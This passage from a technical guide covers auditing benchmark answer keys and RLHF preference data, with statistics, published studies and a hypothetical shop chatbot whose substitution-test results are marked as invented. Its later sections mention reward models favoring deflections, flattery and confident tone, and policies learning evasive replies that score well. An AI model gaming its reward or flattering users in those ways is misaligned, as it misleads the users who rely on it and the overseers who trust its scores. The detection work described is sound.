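Another random sample would give a slightly different rate, so the shop should report a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. The Wilson interval works well for small samples and low rates. If a share p of n items is faulty, it is

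[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For the shop, this gives 6.6% to 14.9%. The next table shows how the interval narrows with larger samples when 10% of the items are faulty.

| Items checked | Faulty items | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 4.3% to 21.4% |
| 100 | 10 | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| 200 | 20 | 6.6% to 14.9% |
| 400 | 40 | 7.4% to 13.3% |

Stuhlmann and colleagues found 2 wrong answers in their 120 items, a rate of 1.7%. The interval runs from 0.5% to 5.9%, so the true rate could easily be three times the estimate. Counting two partly correct answers as well raises the rate to 3.3% (1.3% to 8.3%). These intervals account for chance in which items were sampled, but not for mistakes by the annotators.

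The overall rate also doesn't show where the faults are. Both wrong answers were to software questions about when a change first appeared, which no document answers directly. In one, the reference put a release candidate (a trial version) after the final release. The sample had only ten such questions, so their error rate is 20%, with an interval of 6% to 51%. The researchers had already checked these questions by hand when they built the dataset. Errors concentrated in one type of question could teach a model a wrong rule about version order.

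### Reweight an uneven sample

Auditors often include extra suspicious items on purpose, because they find more faults that way for the same amount of work. The raw rate is then too high. To correct it, they calculate the rate for each group and weight it by the group's size in the full dataset:

rate in the dataset = sum of (group's share of the dataset × rate in the group)

Suppose customers complained about 200 of the shop's 2,000 replies. The annotators check 100 of these and find 40 faulty, then check 100 of the other 1,800 and find 5 faulty. The raw rate is 45 in 200, or 22.5%, but weighting each group by its share of all replies gives 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5%, or 8.5%.

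The correction was much larger for Tsang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MOSAIC*, a benchmark about long histories of messages, pictures, video and speech. They had an AI model try to answer each candidate question from the evidence, and 70 of the 100 items in their first audit were ones that it had failed. Only 69.0% of the reference answers in this sample were correct. But the model had passed 740 of the 784 answerable questions in the released benchmark. After checking another 100 of those, the researchers estimated that 97.7% of their answers were correct. They counted the other 44 as all correct, which gives

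(740 × 97.7% + 44 × 100%) / 784 = 97.8%

The interval is 96.3% to 99.4%. Counting all 44 answers as correct is generous, because the annotators had restored these items after the model failed them, under a rule that excluded an item only if all three judged its evidence invalid. If half of the 44 were wrong, the estimate would fall to 95.0%, so the assumption matters, but far less than the weighting.

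### Estimate how many faults the search missed

A program or an AI model can search the whole dataset for suspect items much faster than people can. To find out what it misses, people need to check a random sample of the items it didn't flag.

Behnam and colleagues read 119 unflagged items by hand and found no faults in the reference replies or the messages they cited. Other unflagged items could still be faulty. If a share p of all unflagged items were faulty, the chance of drawing 119 sound ones would be (1 − p)^119, which is 5% when p is 2.5% and lower when p is higher. So 2.5% is a reasonable upper limit on the share of faulty items, provided the 119 were a random sample. This limit is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of items checked, so the shop would have to check about 300 unflagged replies and find no faults to bring it down to 1%.

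The limit is on the share of unflagged items that are faulty, not on the share of all faults that the search missed. The auditing model flagged 443 of 1,530 items for possible faults of this kind, so up to 27 of the remaining 1,087 could be faulty. Hand reading confirmed between half and three-quarters of the flags, or roughly 220 to 330 items, so the search could have missed about a tenth of all the faults.

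### Use disagreement between models and the key

If 10% of the shop's replies are faulty, about 200 of the 2,000 need repair, and the random sample included only 20 of them. One way to find more is to have several models answer every question and flag the questions where most of the models contradict the reference.

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited the answer keys of eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions in total. They ran ten models and flagged a question if at least half of the models with a readable answer gave the same answer and it differed from the key. They flagged 1,140 questions, and GPT-5.4 checked 998 of them by searching authoritative sources, such as official databases of software vulnerabilities.

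| Verdict | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The key is wrong | 238 | 23.8% |
| The key is right | 653 | 65.4% |
| The key and the models' answer are both wrong | 16 | 1.6% |
| Uncertain | 91 | 9.1% |

Two people reviewed 50 of these verdicts and upheld 46. One confirmed error was in a question about the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data. Most models correctly answered 52 bytes, but the answer key had 60.

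*A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Gaben, Sbahi et al., 2026) reports a similar success rate with 3,465 questions on classical Islamic scholarship. The team flagged questions when two leading models both scored low or two AI judges disagreed sharply, and also flagged some where the passage didn't fit. Experts reviewed 462 questions and found that 112 (24%) needed correction.

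Automatically replacing the key with the majority answer would be a mistake, because there are about three false alarms for every real fault. In the cybersecurity benchmarks, it would have corrected 238 keys and spoiled 653.

The researchers checked only questions that the models had flagged, so the 23.8% is also not an error rate for the benchmarks. They confirmed wrong keys in 0.5% of all the questions, but there could be many more among the 47,522 that the models didn't flag. If only 1% of those had wrong keys, that would be 475 questions, about twice as many as the search found.

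A search based on disagreement can't find errors that most of the models share with the key. If the person who wrote the key relied on a popular misconception, the models may have learned it from similar sources, so their answers match the key and the search doesn't flag the question. The search also misses a wrong key when the models give many different answers, because no single alternative reaches half. For the shop, it would probably catch "any of our shops" but miss "More than two weeks", because the models' answer of "thirty days" doesn't contradict it.

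### Look at which models get a question right

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, look at which models get a question right as well as how many do. They start from the common practice of summing up a model's ability in its average score. If that score contains all the relevant information about ability, it follows that

P(model i gets question j right) = σ(θᵢ − zⱼ)

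Here θᵢ is the model's ability, zⱼ is the question's difficulty, and σ is the function used in the Bradley-Terry formula. This is the Rasch model from educational testing. It implies that a stronger model has a better chance on every question, so success on each question should correlate positively with the total score and with success on the other questions. A question with a low or negative correlation is suspect.

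Suppose five chatbots take the shop's test and score from 50% to 90% overall. The table shows whether each chatbot's answer matches the reference for three questions.

| Reference answer | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | Correlation with total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | no | no | yes | yes | yes | 0.87 |
| A mistake that weaker chatbots also make | yes | yes | yes | no | no | −0.87 |
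| A mistake that all five make | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | undefined |

The majority rule would miss the fault in the second row, because only two of the five chatbots disagree with the reference. The correlation reveals it, because those two are the best of the five. Neither method can find the fault in the last row, since the results don't vary.

Truong and colleagues tested three statistics of this kind on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in which earlier reviewers had judged 88 of 997 questions invalid. All three found the invalid questions with fewer checks than two simpler methods based on how much the models' results varied or agreed. Each missed some, so it helps to combine them. On nine benchmarks, experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of the questions flagged by the statistics. This is much better than the 24% from disagreement, but the benchmarks were different and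 84% was the best result, not the average.

These methods need results from many models, and they can mislead when a test measures several abilities. If the shop's test included a few questions in French, a chatbot that was weak overall but good at French could get the highest scores on them. The questions would then look faulty even if their reference answers were correct.

### Repair the answers

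The right repair for an item depends on its label. Wrong and nonresponsive references need replacing, and partial ones need the missing information. If several answers are acceptable, the auditor can add them as references. Ambiguous questions need rewording. Items that nobody can verify are usually best dropped, though dropping many may make the test easier.

Gaben and colleagues repaired all 112 of their faulty items. Many items needed more than one change. The experts reworded 82 questions and revised 78 reference answers, so questions needed correction about as often as answers. They also changed the scoring rules for 58 open questions by revising which answers the grader accepts or how many it requires. About 7.5% of the open questions without a source passage needed correction, compared with 1.1% of the multiple-choice questions.

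Repaired items need to be audited again. Behnam and colleagues also built a set of about 3,300 questions about the people in the conversations, and their auditing model found faults in 51.3% of them. The main cause was a late rewrite of the conversations that changed some facts, so a question could mention Tuesday when the message it cited had been changed to Wednesday. Correcting the wording reduced the rate to 39.2%, and replacing items that still had faults reduced it to 28.8%. Of the replacements, 10.2% were faulty.

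Repairing only the items that models flag also biases the benchmark. When most models contradict a wrong key, the item gets flagged, and correcting it usually raises their scores. Items where the models make the same mistake as the key don't get flagged, so the corrections that would lower their scores are missed. The corrected benchmark can therefore overstate the models' accuracy. The shop can reduce this problem by also applying the repairs from its random sample, which includes errors of both kinds.

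### Rescore and compare the rankings

After the repairs, the auditor should grade the same saved responses against the old and new references. Any change in the scores then comes from the references, not from chance differences between two runs of a model. If a repair changed the question, the models have to answer it again.

Small repairs can change a ranking considerably when the leading models have similar scores. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place on GSM8K after invalid questions, about 5% of the total by their estimate, were removed. Counting how many places each model moved, or computing Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings, shows whether earlier comparisons still hold.

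Repairs can also change a score by changing the task. After Behnam and colleagues repaired their questions, the score of a keyword search for the relevant messages rose from 0.356 to 0.480, while the scores of three other methods hardly changed. The researchers explain that the repaired questions again used the same words as the messages. They reasonably treat the new score as a correction, but repeating the messages' wording in the questions also makes the task easier for a keyword search.

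New references can improve an evaluation, as the freelance writers' summaries did for XSum, but a later or more expert reference isn't necessarily more accurate. In *Same Output, Different Gold*, Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026) studied a benchmark for finding personal information, such as names and phone numbers, in customers' messages in six languages. Two annotators marked each message, and the benchmark's makers stored one set of marks as the reference. Experts later re-marked 2,628 of the messages from scratch, and their marks differed from the stored ones on 22.0%.

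That doesn't mean 22% of the stored references were wrong. When the original annotators chose the same stretch of text, they agreed on its type of information about 97% of the time. They mostly disagreed about where an item began and ended, such as whether a title is part of a name or a country code part of a phone number. The experts could easily have followed different conventions too, and the benchmark counts any difference in boundaries as an error.

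Kulshreshtha and colleagues then scored the two annotators' work against each reference, as if the annotators were competing systems.

| Reference | Annotator A | Annotator B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | 91.62 | 88.79 | 2.83 |
| Experts' | 86.67 | 86.79 | −0.12 |

Annotator A's lead over B disappeared when the experts' marks replaced the stored reference. It shrank by 2.95 points (95% interval 1.97 to 3.87), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The stored reference favored A because the benchmark's makers followed an undocumented rule of almost always keeping A's version when the annotators disagreed and nobody reviewed the case. The experts' marks matched A's and B's equally often, so they are a fairer reference for this comparison, but not necessarily a more accurate one.

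The study scored people's work, so the effect on models could be larger or smaller, but its advice applies to both. Dataset makers should keep every annotator's labels, publish the rule for choosing between them, and report how much scores and leads change with a different defensible reference. If the shop's annotators disagree about whether the thirty days include the day of purchase, the policy may not settle the question. The shop should then record both readings, or accept either one, instead of treating the second annotator's answer as a correction.

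## How to audit preference data and the reward model trained on it

The shop can check a reply against its returns policy, but it has no document that shows which of two replies a person should have preferred. As with reference answers, auditors can have people use a codebook to relabel a random sample of pairs, and can report the result with an interval. To search the rest of a large dataset, they often look for labels that contradict reward model scores.

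### Scoring the strength of each label

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset, with the pairs in random order. They then computed for each pair

strength = average over the ten models of [r(chosen) − r(rejected)]

About 25% of the pairs had a negative strength, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected reply higher than the chosen one, even though they had trained on the opposite label.

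In one of these pairs, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen reply is "That's a tough one", the rejected one gives several methods, and the strength is −5.86. In another pair, a user wants a running routine, and both replies ask what kind. The strength is almost exactly zero, as it should be when two replies are about equally good.

The researchers ranked the pairs by strength and trained new reward models on each tenth of the data. Models trained on either of the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on held-out pairs, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Flipping the labels in the lowest 20% improved the models trained on them.

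They also had GPT-4 label held-out pairs. It agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 strongest pairs, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of the 500 weakest. If GPT-4 was right, flipping the labels of the weakest pairs would correct about five for each one it made wrong, but flipping those near zero would make slightly more labels wrong than it corrected.

*RLTHF* used a simpler rule, flipping every label that its single reward model contradicted. These made up 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, OpenAI's Reddit summary data. The researchers then trained policies with DPO on the labels before and after flipping, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each policy's replies with those of the model before DPO. Flipping raised the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR. With about 4,000 test prompts, the second gain could easily be due to chance.

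### Flipping or removing

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) tested 13 cleaning methods on four datasets and found that removing suspect pairs usually works better than flipping them. One method trained eight reward models on the dataset itself and picked out the pairs with the smallest average gap. Another took a majority vote of six public reward models. The table shows the average score that a separate public reward model gave to policies trained on each version of the data.

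| Dataset | Uncleaned | Own models: removed | Own models: flipped | Public models: removed | Public models: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 6.33 | 5.25 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 3.89 | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.48 | 6.13 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.53 | 5.21 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing the pairs that the public models voted against gave the best score on every dataset. Flipping the labels that looked doubtful according to models trained on the same dataset lowered the score on HH-RLHF, which conflicts with the two earlier studies. The studies used different models and graders, so it isn't clear which result would hold elsewhere. The public models may also share preferences with the public model that did the scoring, which would inflate the voting method's scores.

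Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the vote had flagged and 50 that it had not. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Both replies to these prompts were usually generic or made up, so neither was worth preferring, and flipping the label would only favor the other bad reply.

Removing a flagged pair is a safer default than flipping its label. If the label was correct, removal loses one good example, while flipping adds an error. Flipping makes sense for the pairs with the most negative strengths, if people check a sample and confirm that most of those labels are reversed.

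### When a model corrects the data it learned from

All these methods can fail if a model trained on faulty labels is used to decide which labels are faulty. Suppose 80% of the shop's raters preferred "any of our shops" to "thirty days". Ten reward models trained on their choices would all learn to score "any of our shops" higher. The wrong labels would then have positive strength, and the correct 20% would have negative strength. Flipping the negative ones would remove the only correct labels, and training more models on the same pairs wouldn't prevent this.

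The later experiments in *RLTHF* show how this can affect an evaluation. They test a method that combines AI labels with a few human ones, and they all use the flipped labels as the human ground truth. The method's reward model reached 91.8% accuracy on HH-RLHF. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) reports 68% for an ordinary reward model tested on HH-RLHF's own labels. The models and methods differ, but part of the gap probably arises because flipping had already replaced the labels that a reward model finds hardest to predict.

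One remedy is to audit the data with a model that was not trained on it. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4's labels for this, and Yeh and Li used public reward models. Independence is hard to guarantee, though, because public models may have trained on the same datasets or learned similar preferences from other ones.

Fresh human labels are better evidence. The shop could draw 100 pairs from each of several ranges of strength and have two people relabel them without seeing the original label or the strength. The sample should include the pairs with the highest strength, because a mistake shared by most raters would end up there. The form should include the option "neither reply answers the question". The shop could then use the results to decide whether to flip, remove or keep the labels in each range.

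New labels also add information that the models lack. *RLTHF* started from AI labels and used the reward model to refine them for five rounds without human help, which raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 75.0% to 75.7%. With targeted labels added in each round, accuracy reached 87.7%. The size of that gain is uncertain because these were again the flipped labels, but refinement without new labels clearly achieved little.

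### Tracing a score back to training pairs

An auditor may already know that the reward model scores deflections too high and want to find the pairs responsible. Influence functions estimate how a model's results would change if one training pair counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied them to reward models with a small set of checked pairs:

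influence of pair i = −(gradient of the loss on the checked pairs) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the loss on pair i)

A gradient shows how the loss changes with each model parameter, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If pair i has a positive influence, giving it more weight would increase the loss on the checked pairs, so its label may be harmful.

Computing H exactly is impossible for a large model, so the researchers approximated it and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Compressing the gradients of 100,000 pairs took about 11 hours, and computing the influences then took a minute and a half. The approximation may be less accurate for models larger than the 8-billion-parameter one they tested.

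They first planted errors in HH-RLHF by flipping 6.56% of the labels to favor longer replies. Their method ranked a planted error above an unaltered pair 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for other statistical methods. The rate was 71% for labels flipped to favor flattery or agreement.

They then searched the original labels for a bias towards length and had people check the 100 pairs with the most harmful influence.

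| Pairs checked | Label wrong | Label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most harmful | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The search found wrong labels at more than three times the rate of random sampling. But flipping all 100 labels would have corrected 47 and made 38 wrong, so people still need to read what the search finds.

The checked pairs must test for the specific fault being audited. To find labels that favored length, Min and colleagues used pairs in which the better reply was also short. As few as 50 checked pairs were enough, but the 80% fell to 62% when the pairs came from another dataset. The shop would therefore need about 50 of its own questions, each with a direct answer marked as better than a deflection.

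### Training that tolerates errors

Developers can also leave the labels alone and change the training. Label smoothing treats each label as only probably right. If p is the probability that the model gives to the chosen reply, the loss becomes

loss = −(1 − α) log p − α log(1 − p)

With α at 0.1, this loss is lowest when p is 90%, which corresponds to a gap of 2.20 between the scores. The ordinary loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so a mistaken label keeps pushing the scores further in the wrong direction.

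Label smoothing can't reverse a mistake that most raters share. If a share q of them chose the deflection, the predicted probability of that choice that minimizes the loss is α + (1 − 2α)q, where α is the amount of smoothing. With q at 60% and α at 0.1, that is 58%, so the reward model still scores the deflection higher.

Zhang and colleagues compared several methods on HH-RLHF, with and without extra random flips. They also tested a reward model that dropped its highest-loss pairs from each batch, and two models that chose pairs for each other. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

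| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| Label smoothing | 69.8% | 69.3% | 57.2% |
| Correction for a known flip rate | 74.0% | 69.2% | 62.8% |
| Less weight on suspect pairs | 72.5% | 72.9% | 51.3% |
| One model filtering its own pairs | 71.2% | 70.4% | 67.6% |
| Two models filtering for each other | 77.6% | 76.2% | 74.4% |

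The three modified losses (rows two to four) helped at lower flip rates but did worse than the ordinary loss when the researchers flipped 40% of the labels. If 20% of the labels were already wrong, 44% would be wrong after those flips, which leaves very little signal. On another dataset, UltraFeedback, two of the three still helped at 40%.

Two models did better than one because each provided a check on the other's mistakes. However, both trained on the same data, and the added errors were random, so the experiment doesn't show that a second model would catch systematic errors in the labels.

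Pan and colleagues propose a method that leaves out labels that conflict with those of similar items. With artificial errors in the HelpSteer data, the reward model could predict 30.8% of the variation in the true labels using this method, up from 8.7% without it. The best of 15 rival methods reached 27.5%. The benefit to policies was smaller, with one policy's score on HarmBench, a safety test, rising from 0.727 to 0.745.

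They acknowledge that the method could fail when errors look like a consistent pattern. If most labels for returns questions favored naming the shops, the method could treat a correct label favoring "thirty days" as an exception and discard it.

### What the reward model learned

A reward model's scores don't match every label it was trained on, so auditing the data can't show exactly what the model learned. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a small public reward model, one trained without HH-RLHF and one with it. GPT-4 Turbo also judged the replies and picked neither reply in 73% of the pairs. The last column covers the rest.

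| Version without HH-RLHF | Version with HH-RLHF | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the label | Agreed | 48% | 86% |
| Disagreed | Agreed | 26% | 74% |
| Disagreed | Disagreed | 18% | 34% |
| Agreed | Disagreed | 8% | 47% |

After training, the model scored the rejected reply higher in 26% of the pairs (the last two rows). In 8% of all pairs, it had scored the preferred reply higher before training, and training on other pairs presumably reversed the order.

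GPT-4 Turbo also tended to reject the labels that the reward model never learned, so many of those labels may be mistakes, or the two models may share a bias. Revel and colleagues warned of circularity when language models assess each other, and found that many pairs were too similar to separate. A larger reward model might also learn more of the labels, including the bad ones.

To see which qualities the model rewarded, the researchers labeled each reply for 19 features and fitted

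reward = baseline for the prompt + sum of (effect of each feature the reply has)

Training on HH-RLHF raised the estimated effect of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered the effect of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. The shop could add "answers the question" as a feature. If its estimated effect were near zero, the reward model would be scoring responses on something other than whether they answer the question.

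### A substitution test

A more direct test is to give the reward model several replies to the same question that differ mainly in whether they answer it. The shop could choose 200 questions that the reward model was not trained on and prepare four replies to each. Here are the four replies to "How many days do I have to return the kettle?"

| Reply | Text |
|---|---|
| Direct correct answer | You can return the kettle within thirty days of purchase |
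| Answer to a neighboring question | The kettle comes with a guarantee that lasts two years |
| Deflection | It's best to return a kettle as soon as possible |
| Stored reference | You can return the kettle to any of our shops |

Each reply has ten words because reward models often favor longer replies. The shop can't change the stored reference, so it writes the other replies to the same length.

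The replies being compared should also match in tone. When Revel and colleagues had a model reword some HH-RLHF replies without changing their meaning, the reward model's agreement with the labels fell from 74% to 71%, and changes in how positive the replies sounded explained part of the drop. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that an assertive tone affects how many factual errors people notice, so a reward model trained on people's choices may favor confident replies.

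The shop then counts how often the direct answer gets the highest score in each pairing. These results are invented.

| Topic | Questions | Beats neighboring answer | Beats deflection | Beats stored reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | 40 | 95% | 45% | 35% |
| Delivery | 60 | 95% | 90% | 55% |
| Guarantees | 50 | 96% | 90% | 52% |
| Repairs | 50 | 94% | 90% | 54% |
| All | 200 | 95% | 81% | 50% |

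The reward model scores the direct answer higher than a deflection 81% of the time overall, but less than half the time on returns. The 95% interval for the 40 returns questions is wide, from 31% to 60%, yet even its upper end is far below the 90% for other topics. The near-perfect results against neighboring answers show that the reward model can recognize the subject of a question, which is not enough to reject a deflection.

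About 50% is reasonable against the stored reference if most references are direct answers, since two good answers should win about equally often. The shop should therefore report this column separately for references that its earlier audit labeled nonresponsive, because the direct answer should nearly always beat those.

Running the same test on a version of the reward model trained without the shop's preference data would help locate the cause. If that version scores the direct answers about returns higher, the shop's labels are probably the cause.

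Some published benchmarks contain similar pairs. RewardBench includes pairs in which the rejected reply answers a related but different instruction, and others in which it refuses a harmless request. RM-Bench focuses on subtle errors and style differences, so it is a better test for wrong answers than for nonresponsive ones. A good score on either benchmark is weak evidence against a fault confined to one shop's questions about returns.

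### Checking the trained policy

Even if the reward model usually scores the direct answer higher, a policy may find deflections that score higher than any the shop wrote. A quick way to look for them is to sample 64 replies to each question from the policy before training and read the one the reward model scores highest. If these top replies are nonresponsive more often than randomly chosen ones, training will probably make the policy more evasive.

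After training, the shop should run the old and new policies on the same questions, mix the replies, and have annotators label them without knowing which policy produced each one. Suppose 12 questions go from a direct answer to a nonresponsive one and 3 go the other way. If training had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. Repeating the check at several points in training would show whether the reward keeps rising after the share of direct answers starts to fall.

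The annotators should check facts against the shop's policy instead of relying on how convincing a reply sounds. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes a model's output disproportionately more assertive. A model trained this way could therefore seem more accurate to raters without making fewer errors. The shop should also count needless refusals separately from justified ones.

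If the nonresponsive replies are mostly about one topic, the shop can pair each with a direct answer and use these as the checked pairs for influence functions. The influence functions would then give the shop a short list of training labels to reread.
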